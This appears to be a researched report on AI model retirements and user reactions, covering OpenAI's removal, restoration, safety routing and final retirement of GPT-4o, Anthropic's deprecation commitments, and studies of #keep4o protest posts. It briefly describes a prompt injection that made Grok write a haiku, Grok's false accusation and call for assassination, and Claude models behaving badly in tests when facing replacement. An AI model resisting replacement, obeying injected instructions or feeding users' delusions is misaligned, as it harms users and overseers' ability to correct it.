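In August 2026, after Grok falsely accused Musk and called for an assassination, the chatbot itself gave a "prompt-injection glitch" as the explanation, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that a model will read. This explanation was possible, since a user had shown in February 2025 that hidden instructions in an X post could make Grok write a haiku. But a chatbot normally can't inspect the company's logs, so its explanation of its own failure is little better than a guess.

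By October 2026, Grok's choice of candidates looked very different from the one that had annoyed PJ Media. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that the research team Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to recommend a candidate in each of 479 US elections, three times per election. Among the answers that named a Democrat or a Republican, Grok chose the Republican about 92% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat about 97% of the time. Both models had web search and had been told not to evade the question. When Convovo turned search off and listed the candidates by name and party, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the elections.

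Convovo used the API, and both companies' chat apps refused to answer the same question. Its results therefore can't show what ordinary users would see, or whether Grok's preference had changed since the Virginia ballot. They also don't show whether the preference came from training, from the pages Grok found or from an instruction. An up-to-date repository would at least have let readers check for such an instruction.

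## GPT-4o removed, restored and then switched without notice, August to December 2025

In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the day it released GPT-5. Three months earlier, it had promised to tell users about even subtle changes to ChatGPT's models. Users protested, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within five days. In September, some of these customers found that ChatGPT was answering certain messages with another model even when they had selected GPT-4o. OpenAI had announced this in a blog post, but many users still accused the company of deception.

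### The launch of GPT-5

On August 7, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). OpenAI retired seven other models at the same time. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) quotes the retirement notice from release notes dated the same day. Users lost the old models as soon as their accounts received GPT-5, and their existing conversations reopened in the closest GPT-5 equivalent. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API.

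With GPT-5, OpenAI wanted to replace a confusing menu of models with a router that would choose for users. Paying users had been choosing between names like o3, o4-mini and o4-mini-high, and many people never changed the default. The launch demonstration included an AI-written eulogy for GPT-4o. Wu lists the eulogy among the company statements that became part of the dispute.

Altman wrote on August 8 that the router, or "autoswitcher", "broke" for part of the previous day and made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Some early comparisons with GPT-4o therefore understated GPT-5's ability. But the fault can't explain why people found GPT-5 cold or were angry at losing a choice of models.

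Complaints filled ChatGPT's main Reddit forum within hours. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) quotes a subscriber who used GPT-4o for creative work, o3 for logic and GPT-4.5 for writing, and asked what kind of corporation "deletes a workflow of 8 models overnight". Another user said losing GPT-4o "feels like someone died". According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, a user whose post received 10,000 upvotes called the launch a "bait-and-switch" and said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression.

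The next day, Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and track their usage to decide how long to keep it. On August 10 he said that suddenly withdrawing models people relied on for their work had been "a mistake". By August 12 GPT-4o was in the menu for all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever retired it.

This was one of the fastest reversals in any of these disputes, and OpenAI admitted it had made a mistake. But it restored nothing for free users. One complained on OpenAI's forum, in a thread called *OpenAI is taking GPT-4o away from me despite promising they wouldn't*, that the company was now telling people like them to pay for the old models.

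### Was it about money?

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told The Verge that OpenAI had not removed GPT-4o to save money. He said users found it overwhelming to work out which model suited which question and came to ChatGPT for "a product, not a set of models". Windows Central's *OpenAI pulling GPT-4o from ChatGPT felt like a free hit* reported this explanation but suggested that the removal might still be a way to sell subscriptions, since GPT-4o was now available only to paying users.

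Cost mattered for at least one of the retired models. When OpenAI restored the older models, it offered GPT-4.5 only to Pro subscribers because of the computing hardware it needed. Outsiders didn't know what GPT-4o cost to run, and their guesses contradicted each other. In August a forum user wrote that GPT-4o "must be cheaper to run" and couldn't see why OpenAI would retire it. In October another user was sure that OpenAI was moving people off GPT-4o because GPT-5 was cheaper.

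Turley's explanation accounts for the router but not for why OpenAI gave users no warning. OpenAI could have made GPT-5 the default and left GPT-4o in a settings menu for a few months, which is roughly what it did after the protests. Turley conceded this, saying that ChatGPT was now so large that people needed some predictability, and that OpenAI would give ordinary users the kind of model retirement schedule it already gave businesses.

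On the day it removed GPT-4o, OpenAI gave 30 days' notice that it would withdraw ChatGPT's older voice mode. The notice let users object before they lost the old voice, and on September 9 the company said it would keep that voice available while it worked on their complaints about the new one.

### A warmer GPT-5

On August 15 OpenAI made GPT-5's default personality "warmer and more familiar" because users had found it too reserved. OpenAI's release notes included examples of what users might now see, such as "Good question" or "Great start", and distinguished this warmth from sycophancy. OpenAI also reported there that sycophancy had not increased in its internal tests. These notes were more informative than the April announcement of the flattering GPT-4o.

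The update annoyed a different set of users, and no single default tone could satisfy both groups. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* reported a backlash against it. Earlier that week, Daring Fireball had given "Great question!" as an example of what its author liked least about chatbots.

### What the protesters wrote

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) is the most detailed study of the protest. It covers 1,482 English-language posts on X from August 6 to 14 that used the hashtag #keep4o. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten themes it contained.

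About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described practical dependence on it, and 6.3% did both. A user who had named their companion Rui wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui". Someone with a creative business said losing their "partner" without notice was a huge blow.

The 13% figure for practical dependence probably overstates how many posts were about work. Only 55 posts, or 3.7%, mentioned productivity or automating tasks. The codebook's category also includes 143 posts about feeling validated or understood. More than half of all posts matched none of the ten themes.

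Lai then tested whether people who complained of losing a choice were more likely to protest in terms of rights, such as consent, democracy or user control. A program searched for phrases from a set of word lists. It found rights-based protest in 27.7% of the posts that mentioned a lost choice and in 14.9% of the others, a ratio of 1.85 (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.68). Breaking the posts down by how strongly they described the loss gave this result:

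| Wording about lost choice | Posts | Rights-based protest | Protest about attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or only implied | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| Explicit, such as "can't choose" | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Coercive, such as "forced" | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

Rights-based protest jumps only in the last row, where 16 of 31 posts are rights-based. Protest about attachment shows no similar pattern. Reactance theory would predict this difference.

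But these are associations, and fairly fragile ones. Everyone in the study was reacting to the same event, so there was no comparison group of people who were given a choice or notice before losing GPT-4o. People who already think in terms of rights may be more likely to write "forced". Lai says this in the methods section, but calls the loss of choice "a key catalyst" in the abstract.

The word lists cause further problems. The list for lost choice caught only about a tenth of the posts that human readers thought mentioned it. Judging from the study's accuracy figures, readers found roughly 670 such posts and the program flagged about 83, so the "others" in the comparison included hundreds of people complaining about a lost choice. The lists also seem to overlap. "Removed without consent" is an example of coercive wording and "consent" is an example of rights-based protest, so one phrase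 could count as both and inflate the figure in the last row.

The posts also came from just 381 accounts, and the ten busiest wrote 28.1% of them. The confidence interval treats each post as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. People who use the hashtag #keep4o also already want GPT-4o kept. The study is good evidence of why committed protesters said they were angry, but it can't show how most ChatGPT users felt. Wu's larger study, of 61,846 posts up to March 2026, uses the same hashtag.

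### Japanese and English reactions

*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from August 8 and 9. Emotional attachment appeared in 78.4% of the Japanese posts and 38.2% of the English ones. The English posts contained more jokes, insults and criticism of OpenAI as a company. Naito attributes the difference to culture, arguing that Japanese users tend to see themselves more in terms of their relationships.

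The gap is large, but the study doesn't test that explanation. Over 90% of the posts came from X, where Japanese and English speakers may differ in age and in how they use the site and ChatGPT. Naito didn't adjust for these differences.

Naito was also the only human coder, with GPT-5 as the second coder, and settled all disagreements. Under the study's rules, posts with an ambiguous emotional tone went into the more emotional category. Such posts were more common in Japanese, so this rule may have widened the gap.

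Naito limited the study to 48 hours partly because OpenAI kept adjusting GPT-5 without a version number that outsiders could check. In a longer study, nobody could have told whether people were getting used to GPT-5 or reacting to a different version of it.

### Did bringing GPT-4o back calm people?

Lai's collection includes a post thanking OpenAI for returning GPT-4o and another offering to forgive the company "if you keep 4o forever", a condition OpenAI was never likely to meet. Both users responded to the model's return, as the research on reactance would suggest. Neither Lai nor Naito measured whether protest fell after August 12.

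Within nine days, OpenAI also repaired the router, raised usage limits, restored GPT-4o, admitted a mistake and made GPT-5 warmer, so even a careful count of posts couldn't have shown the effect of each step.

After OpenAI restored GPT-4o, its users knew that protest worked and that the company was watching usage to decide the model's future, so they had good reason to keep checking whether they were getting the model they had selected.

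### The switching of sensitive conversations

On September 2, OpenAI published *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), a post about users in distress. OpenAI said ChatGPT would "soon begin to route some sensitive conversations" to a reasoning model, such as when it detected signs of acute distress, whichever model the user had selected.

In late September, GPT-4o users began noticing answers that didn't sound like GPT-4o. On September 27, a user on X published technical data showing that ChatGPT was sending some messages to a model called "gpt-5-chat-safety", which OpenAI had never mentioned. Many subscribers concluded that the company was deceiving them. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* quotes one subscriber who called the model menu "basically UI theater" and notes that users couldn't turn the switching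 off.

Turley confirmed the practice the same day, writing that OpenAI had "started testing a new safety routing system" (quoted in Willison, 2025). When a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", ChatGPT might switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such cases. It switched one message at a time and would tell users which model was active if they asked.

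The most detailed user investigation appeared a day later. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025) examined 48 exchanges between ChatGPT and one user, who had named it Nexus. ChatGPT kept the selected model when the user wrote "Distil that last reply for me," but switched to the safety model when the user wrote "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me." Lex concluded that the system was policing affection rather than detecting distress, and suggested that the switching might break Australian consumer law.

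The data are good evidence that ChatGPT sometimes switched models over harmless messages. They can't show how often this happened to other people, or that OpenAI intended it. A classifier that reacts to emotional language in general would produce the same results as a policy against affection. Lex's examples also came from GPT-5's automatic mode, in which users had already agreed to let ChatGPT choose the model. The complaint is stronger for people who had picked GPT-4o, and Turley confirmed that the switching affected them too.

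### Why the blog post didn't prevent the accusations

The September 2 post disclosed the policy clearly enough for anyone who read it closely. The blogger Reece (2025) quoted the key sentence, including the part about overriding the user's selection, and called it "a good change". But OpenAI failed to tell people when the policy took effect or when it applied to them.

Most GPT-4o users had little reason to read that post. Its subtitle mentioned sensitive conversations and parental controls, and someone using GPT-4o to write fiction might reasonably have assumed that neither concerned them. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI previews new safety features for ChatGPT* (2025) may have added to the confusion by describing the plan as an update to GPT-5's router, which people who avoided GPT-5 would probably ignore.

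The post also said "soon" and gave no date. The first entry about the switching in OpenAI's ChatGPT release notes is from October 3, after the dispute had begun. The notes may be incomplete, since they also lack the August retirement notice that Willison quoted. If they are complete, OpenAI broke its May promise to announce subtle changes, because it described the plan weeks earlier but didn't announce the switching when it started.

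The two descriptions also seemed to differ. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI had written of "acute distress" in the September post, whereas Turley referred to sensitive and emotional topics in general. Lex treated this as a contradiction, though strictly it wasn't one, because OpenAI had given acute distress only as an example. But readers who remembered the example would have expected far fewer switches than they saw.

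In August, the day after GPT-5's launch, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to "make it more transparent about which model is answering a given query". Seven weeks later, users were studying technical data to find out which model was answering them.

This case counts against the prediction that announcing a change in advance leads to fewer accusations of concealment, at least when the announcement is a blog post that most affected users never see. Users who missed the post learn of the change only when an unexpected model answers a private message, even if the company published the post three weeks earlier.

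### What a label could and couldn't settle

OpenAI's account of how users could identify the answering model changed over the next two weeks.

| Date | When ChatGPT might switch | How users could tell |
|---|---|---|
| September 2 | Some sensitive conversations, such as those showing acute distress | Not mentioned |
| September 27 | Conversations touching on sensitive and emotional topics | By asking ChatGPT |
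| October 3 | Sensitive parts of conversations, such as those showing acute distress | By asking ChatGPT |
| Mid-October | Messages that may involve sensitive topics, such as acute distress | By a "Used GPT-5" note under the reply |

The last row comes from an OpenAI help page quoted in *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*, a forum thread started by Diana (2025). On the same page, OpenAI warned that ChatGPT's statements about its own identity could be wrong, and called the note the "source of truth". Turley had told worried users to rely on a check that OpenAI later described as unreliable.

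The note was also easy to miss. One user in the thread said it didn't appear in the mobile app, and that on a computer they had to hover over a tiny icon to see it. A user in another thread, *GPT 4o deprecated on ChatGPT App*, described the same icon and suspected a "silent phase-out" of GPT-4o.

Diana believed that GPT-4o's fiction had become flat since about October 9. She scored examples from before the change at 14 out of 14 and examples from after it at 4. Another user replied that ChatGPT was silently answering with GPT-5. If every reply had carried a visible label, Diana could have seen which model wrote the flat ones. The switching would have explained her complaint if they had all come from GPT-5, while flat replies from GPT-4o would have given her a better case that OpenAI had changed the model itself. Without labels on her examples, users in the thread argued about both possibilities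 and resolved neither.

A label can't prove why the switch happened. In the same thread, a user who knew about the note called OpenAI's safety concerns an excuse and said the real reason was cost, citing the lower price developers paid for GPT-5. Another commenter disagreed, saying companies set prices for many reasons, including competition. OpenAI could have weakened the accusation by publishing how often ChatGPT switched models and for what kinds of messages, since switching to save money would presumably have affected many ordinary questions too.

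A prominent label could also hurt users. Lex objected that the talk of acute distress treated everyone whose message triggered a switch as a possible crisis case. Someone who has just written something affectionate may not want to see a notice that ChatGPT has classified the conversation as sensitive. A neutral label such as "Answered by GPT-5", with the reason available on request, would have avoided some of this hurt.

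### The case for switching

OpenAI had reasons to worry about GPT-4o's effect on vulnerable users. Days before GPT-5's release, the company acknowledged cases in which GPT-4o "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". Platformer reported that the Wall Street Journal had found dozens of conversations in which ChatGPT made delusional claims to users who seemed to believe them.

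OpenAI published test results on October 27 in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Mental health professionals compared answers from GPT-4o with those from a version of GPT-5 released on October 3, using deliberately difficult conversations. Automated tests compared the October version of GPT-5 with August's version.

| Conversations about | Undesired answers compared with GPT-4o | August GPT-5 followed the rules | October GPT-5 followed the rules |
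|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 39% fewer | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% fewer | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 42% fewer | 50% | 97% |

These results support sending such messages to the October model. They are less informative about the weeks before that, when ChatGPT was using other models. But OpenAI said the October version had only caught up with its reasoning model on these questions, which suggests the reasoning model was already a good choice in September. The low August scores also make it hard to defend the original removal of GPT-4o on safety grounds, though the automated tests don't include GPT-4o for comparison.

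The tests measured whether answers followed OpenAI's own rules, not whether people in distress fared better. Experts agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of ratings. The results also don't cover the drawbacks for users whose harmless messages triggered a switch to another model.

That group may be large even if the detector is accurate, because emergencies are rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking, or 50 in every 100,000. Suppose a detector caught 45 of those 50 and wrongly flagged 1% of the other messages. It would flag about 1,000 harmless messages along with the 45 real ones, so roughly 96% of the switches would be mistakes. OpenAI also wrote in a footnote that catching enough of the dangerous conversations means accepting some false alarms.

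OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users have conversations in a given week that include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, or about a million people out of 700 million weekly users. Nearly everyone who complained about a switch may have been in no danger, and the system may still have helped many people who were.

In mid-October Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health, and acknowledged that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people who had no such problems. He said that the company now had better tools and could relax the restrictions in most cases. Altman mentioned a drawback that Turley's statement had left out, but he did so more than two weeks after users began accusing OpenAI of treating them like children.

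### Loyal users and their critics

People who defended GPT-4o had different reasons, which their critics often treated as the same. Some had lost a companion, some had lost a writing tool, and some objected on principle to paying for a choice that ChatGPT could override. Diana insisted that she wanted psychological realism in fiction, not comfort. She was told that storytelling with GPT-4o had encouraged dangerous delusions in other people, which may be true but doesn't make her complaint about her own fiction wrong.

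The critics also had grounds for concern. Daring Fireball wrote of the most attached users, "These people need help, and that help isn't going to come from a chatbot." Yet the same article said that paying customers could reasonably expect notice before a model was removed, but not permanent access to it. Casey Fiesler, a professor quoted by Willison, thought ChatGPT should be more careful about giving life advice, but also that suddenly taking such advice away from people who relied on it could hurt them. That risk was a reason to withdraw GPT-4o gradually if its users really were dependent on it.

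The argument became more hostile in the autumn. In Diana's thread, a user asked an opponent whether he had flagged their post to moderators, and he denied it. According to Wu, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote of GPT-4o on November 6, "I hope it dies soon," and later deleted the post. This gave people who suspected that OpenAI despised them and was quietly killing the model better evidence than anything they had found in the technical data, though one employee's opinion doesn't establish company policy.

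Most users probably noticed none of this. The Decoder, writing about a question session in which users confronted OpenAI, pointed out that most people who use ChatGPT never explore its models or settings. But BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT* reported that many experts and users had welcomed the safety features.

### More choice by the end of the year

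OpenAI kept the safety switching but gave users more control over ChatGPT's tone and over when they changed models. In November it released *GPT-5.1* (2025), which it described as warmer, and said it had heard from users that AI should be "enjoyable to talk to". ChatGPT's settings now offered tones such as Friendly, Candid and Quirky. OpenAI also kept GPT-5 available for three months so that people could compare the two models and switch at their own pace. It had not allowed this when it removed GPT-4o in August.

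On December 11, OpenAI stopped automatically switching free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan, to a reasoning model for some questions. It wrote in the release notes that this was to "maximize choice". Four months earlier, it had presented automatic selection as the way to spare users from choosing a model.

In November OpenAI gave developers about three months' notice that it would remove one version of GPT-4o from the API. It had not announced a date for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*. OpenAI (2026) set that date at the end of January, giving ChatGPT's users about two weeks' notice.

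## Retiring models with notice: Anthropic's commitments and the end of GPT-4o, November 2025 to March 2026

OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 15 days' notice before it retired GPT-4o for good in February 2026, after giving them none in August 2025, but protest still reached a new peak. Anthropic had meanwhile begun to treat model retirement as needing its own policy, partly for users' sake and partly in case the models themselves had interests.

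### What Anthropic promised

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised on November 4 to keep the weights of every model it had released to the public, and of future models it uses heavily in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a company that still has them can run the model again. Anthropic also promised to interview each model at retirement about its development and use, and to record any preferences it expressed about future models, but did not promise to act on those preferences.

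Anthropic said it could not keep every model available because the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. It listed four drawbacks of retiring models. Users lose models they value, and researchers lose the chance to study them. Some Claude models had also behaved badly in tests with fictional scenarios when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. Finally, and "most speculatively", models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

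The safety argument is that if a model trained on human writing tends to resist being shut down, making shutdown less final might reduce the resistance. This could be true even if the model doesn't feel anything.

In a pilot interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6's responses about its retirement were mostly neutral but included requests that Anthropic standardize the interviews and give more support to users attached to a particular model. Anthropic wrote a standard procedure and published a support page.

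Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it formally retired on January 5, 2026. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, all paying users of its chat app could still select the model, and developers could request access. Anthropic also gave Opus 3 a newsletter for publishing weekly essays for at least three months. Staff would review the essays but not edit them.

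| Measure | Benefit to users | Possible benefit to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the weights | The model could return one day, but nobody gets access now | Retirement is reversible |
| Interviewing the model | Indirect, such as the support page | A record of its preferences |
| Keeping Opus 3 available | Subscribers can go on using it | It remains in use |
| Publishing Opus 3's essays | Little, except for interested readers | It gets an outlet it asked for |

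The evidence that Opus 3 wanted a newsletter is thin. It had said it would like to share its "musings", but Anthropic suggested the newsletter, and the company admits that a model's answers depend on the context of the interview. The Decoder expressed its skepticism in the headline *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*.

Users lose a model they like unless the company keeps it available, and Anthropic did not promise to do that for any model after Opus 3. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz also wanted a practical way to keep using old models, though he called the November commitments "excellent first steps" that went beyond anything he had seen at other labs.

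### Two weeks' notice

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, along with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini. It said it had restored GPT-4o in August 2025 because some subscribers needed more time to move their creative work and preferred the model's "conversational style and warmth". It said their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust traits such as warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI wanted to concentrate on the models most people used, now that it had made those improvements and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

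This announcement was much better than the one in August. OpenAI gave a date and reasons, explained what it had done about earlier complaints, acknowledged that the loss would be frustrating, and published a help document about adjusting to the change.

But 15 days' notice was hard to reconcile with OpenAI's earlier promises. ITPro's *OpenAI admits losing access to GPT-4o will feel frustrating for users* cited Altman's August promise of "plenty of notice". The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reported that in October he had also promised to keep GPT-4o for paying adults. Ordinary users got far less time than the roughly three months OpenAI had given developers before removing one version of the same model. OpenAI did not explain why the notice was so short.

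The announcement could also mislead people who hoped to keep using GPT-4o through the API. OpenAI said there were "no changes at this time" to the API, but it had already told developers it would remove one version, chatgpt-4o-latest, and did so on February 17. Wu points out that this version was the API's counterpart to the GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and that the newest fixed version left for developers dated from November 2024. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported that some users were trying to recreate the model through the API. After February 17 they had to use an older GPT-4o than the one they had been talking to.

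### What 0.1% of users means

A tenth of a percent of ChatGPT's users is still a large number of people. Quiroz-Gutierrez applied the figure to an estimated 100 million daily users and got about 100,000. Applied to the 800 million users that GPT-4o's defenders cited, it would be 800,000. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, put the possible total at "hundreds of thousands". OpenAI did not publish the number, so outsiders can't tell which estimate is right.

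Critics also objected that OpenAI had calculated GPT-4o's usage as a share of all ChatGPT users. Most users don't pay, and only those paying at least $20 a month could select the model. If 50 of every 1,000 users had access and one of them chose GPT-4o on a given day, that would be 0.1% of all users but 2% of those who could have chosen it.

The count may also understate subscribers' interest in GPT-4o. They had to find the model in a submenu for every new chat, and since September ChatGPT had been able to switch some of their messages to another model. People who used GPT-4o only on weekends would not be counted on most days.

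The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) goes too far in calling OpenAI's 0.1% figure a "manufactured statistic". There is no evidence that OpenAI invented it, and even 2% would support the company's claim that most people had moved on. But the figure doesn't measure how much the remaining users stood to lose. OpenAI could have avoided much of this argument by publishing the number of people affected and their share of the subscribers who had access.

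### The reason OpenAI left out

OpenAI's announcement did not mention that GPT-4o might be dangerous. According to the Wall Street Journal report in To Vima, officials had said in internal meetings that they were retiring the model partly because they found its potential for harm hard to contain and preferred to move users to safer models.

OpenAI was facing a growing number of lawsuits. Seven filed in California in November 2025 alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to suicides and psychological injuries, and that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o's release and cut short its safety testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces seven more suits over safety, mental health* (2025). By early February 2026, a judge had ordered 13 cases consolidated. Dupré's *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire “Reckless” Model Linked to Deaths* (2026) reported the retirement mainly as a development in that litigation.

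OpenAI may have kept quiet about safety because an admission could help the people suing it, though this is a guess. Altman had been more open in October, when he said during a livestream that GPT-4o was "causing some users harm that they really didn't want". OpenAI's official explanation in January left out this harm, and a newspaper reported it within two weeks.

Citing safety would also have been more respectful to the remaining users than citing how few they were, although some would have found it insulting. The Decoder describes a man in Arizona who called the removal of GPT-4o "evil" and said the model had talked him out of suicide. It also cites the Human Line Project, a support group that had collected roughly 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most of them involving GPT-4o. Both accounts can be true, but neither shows how often the model helped or harmed people.

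Retiring GPT-4o didn't satisfy the families suing OpenAI either. A press release from the Tech Justice Law Project, a legal advocacy group, included a statement that the families "deserve accountability" and that their cases would continue. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general also announced suits against the company on a single day in October 2026.

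### The campaign and the jokes

GPT-4o's defenders used the two weeks' notice to organize. More than 21,000 people signed a petition on Change.org, according to Small (2026). When Altman appeared on a live podcast on February 6, the host said thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. In a press release, the #keep4o movement demanded continued access, the release of the model's weights and a signed apology, and threatened a mass cancellation of subscriptions on February 13.

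The movement also accused OpenAI of using Altman's October promises to keep people subscribed over the holidays while it planned to remove the model. It considered it suspicious that the retirement date matched a deadline Senator Elizabeth Warren had set for OpenAI to answer questions about its finances, but the shared date is not evidence of a connection. The broken promise is better documented, though OpenAI may simply have changed its plans between October and January.

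The movement also accused OpenAI of instructing GPT-4o to present the move to a newer model as "positive, safe, and beneficial". This would have been easy to check if OpenAI published ChatGPT's system prompts. Such an instruction could be a well-meant attempt to comfort distressed users, but people who already distrusted OpenAI would naturally see it as propaganda delivered by the model they were about to lose.

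OpenAI's employees made the distrust worse. On January 30, according to the press release, one of them posted an invitation to a "4o Funeral", to be held on a San Francisco beach on the day of the model's retirement. The post was later deleted. On February 8, the employee who posts as roon, and who had hoped in November that GPT-4o would die soon, published a parody of the campaign. When someone warned him about provoking the campaign's supporters, he replied that he loved "kicking the hornets nest". The press release is a hostile source and contains a selection of the worst examples, but it includes dates and links to archived copies.

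OpenAI's official post said the company understood users' frustration, while a few of its employees joked about it. The jokes were not company policy, but users could reasonably take them into account. The staff remarks also seemed more candid. In his November post, roon had called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned", meaning roughly that it did not reliably behave as it should. This was closer to the concern officials reportedly raised in private than anything in the January announcement. Leaving that concern out of the announcement made employees' unguarded posts look like the real explanation.

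When Fortune asked for comment, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the existing blog post. On the podcast, Altman did not address the retirement directly but said that relationships with chatbots were now something "we got to worry about more". OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13 as planned. Business, enterprise and education customers could use it in custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

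### What the protesters wrote

Wu, an independent researcher, collected 61,846 original posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between August 2025 and March 2026. The posts came from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. Posting surged when OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August, rose quickly again after the January announcement, and peaked around the February retirement.

A language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to classify. Each post got at most one main theme.

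| Main theme | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's response and users' trust in it | 15.3% |
| Experiences with GPT-4o | 14.9% |
| Organizing the campaign | 10.9% |
| User rights and AI governance | 9.7% |
| What made GPT-4o distinctive | 9.5% |
| Changes to the model's configuration, such as routing | 7.9% |
| How OpenAI handled the transition | 6.7% |
| Alternatives to GPT-4o | 2.3% |
| No clear theme | 22.8% |

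Users had come to focus on OpenAI's conduct at least as much as on the model. In 46% of the posts that made an explicit demand, users wanted the company to disclose, explain or take responsibility for its decisions. In 42% they wanted access to GPT-4o, and in only about 1% they asked for compensation or similar redress.

Wu's counts may understate how many users wanted the model back, so they don't show that an explanation mattered more to these users. Under Wu's coding rules, a hashtag alone could not count as a demand. Everyone in the sample had already written "keep4o", so many may have seen no need to ask for access again. The tiny share for alternatives also reflects who was in the sample. Someone who had happily moved to Claude or GPT-5.2 had little reason to keep using the hashtag, and 28% of posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o said nothing else could adequately replace it.

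The ranking of the top two themes is also uncertain, because they are only 239 posts apart and classifying a few hundred posts differently could reverse their order. Wu had not yet tested how reliably the model assigned themes or demands. Preliminary tests covered only the reasons users gave, in a sample of 200 posts. Five language models and one person agreed moderately well on the main categories, scoring 0.61 to 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

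The February peak doesn't show that giving notice made people angrier than removing the model without warning, because by then the campaign had six months of practice and this time OpenAI was not giving in. But notice gave the protesters a deadline to organize around, so a company that announces a retirement should probably expect the loudest objections before and around the retirement date.

### Had ChatGPT lost its empathy?

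Many protesters said OpenAI's newer models were colder. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this by comparing GPT-4o with o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations in which a user sought support, for example after losing a job or while considering suicide. Each model went through every conversation five times, and software scored the 2,100 answers, 700 per model, from 1 to 10.

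| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognizing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The small differences in empathy could easily be due to chance, but the changes in the other two rows probably are not. GPT-5-mini was better at noticing danger but more willing to give advice that the scoring rules reserved for professionals. Some alarming answers don't show up in the averages. When a 17-year-old described self-harm, GPT-4o's score for recognizing a crisis fell to 3.6 early in the conversation, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. In a conversation about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for avoiding unsafe advice, compared with 7.64 for GPT-5-mini.

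The researchers suggest that people remembered GPT-4o as warmer because its answers varied more and a few were unusually moving. This is possible, but they didn't ask any users. Their figures give this explanation only limited support, since o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more than GPT-4o's.

The study doesn't show that the protesters imagined the difference. Its software measured how well an answer recognized and validated someone's feelings, not whether it had a familiar voice or a sense of humor. All three models had been told to "be warm", which may have hidden differences in their normal tone. Scores close to 9 also left little room for one model to stand out. The comparison didn't include GPT-5.2, the model most users were moving to. No human experts checked the scores, and one of the researchers founded the company that makes the scoring software. OpenAI accepted that some people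 preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

The results on crisis recognition are more useful because they support the safety concern that OpenAI didn't mention. The company had published its own comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5 in October, with similar implications, and could have cited it in January.

### What notice achieved

Notice gave people time to save their conversations, try other models and say goodbye. It also changed what users accused OpenAI of hiding. In September they had accused it of secretly switching their model. In February they could not say it had hidden the retirement, so they accused it of hiding when and why it had made the decision. This fits the prediction that announcing a change only partly reduces claims of concealment. OpenAI had also weakened its position by giving less notice than it had promised.

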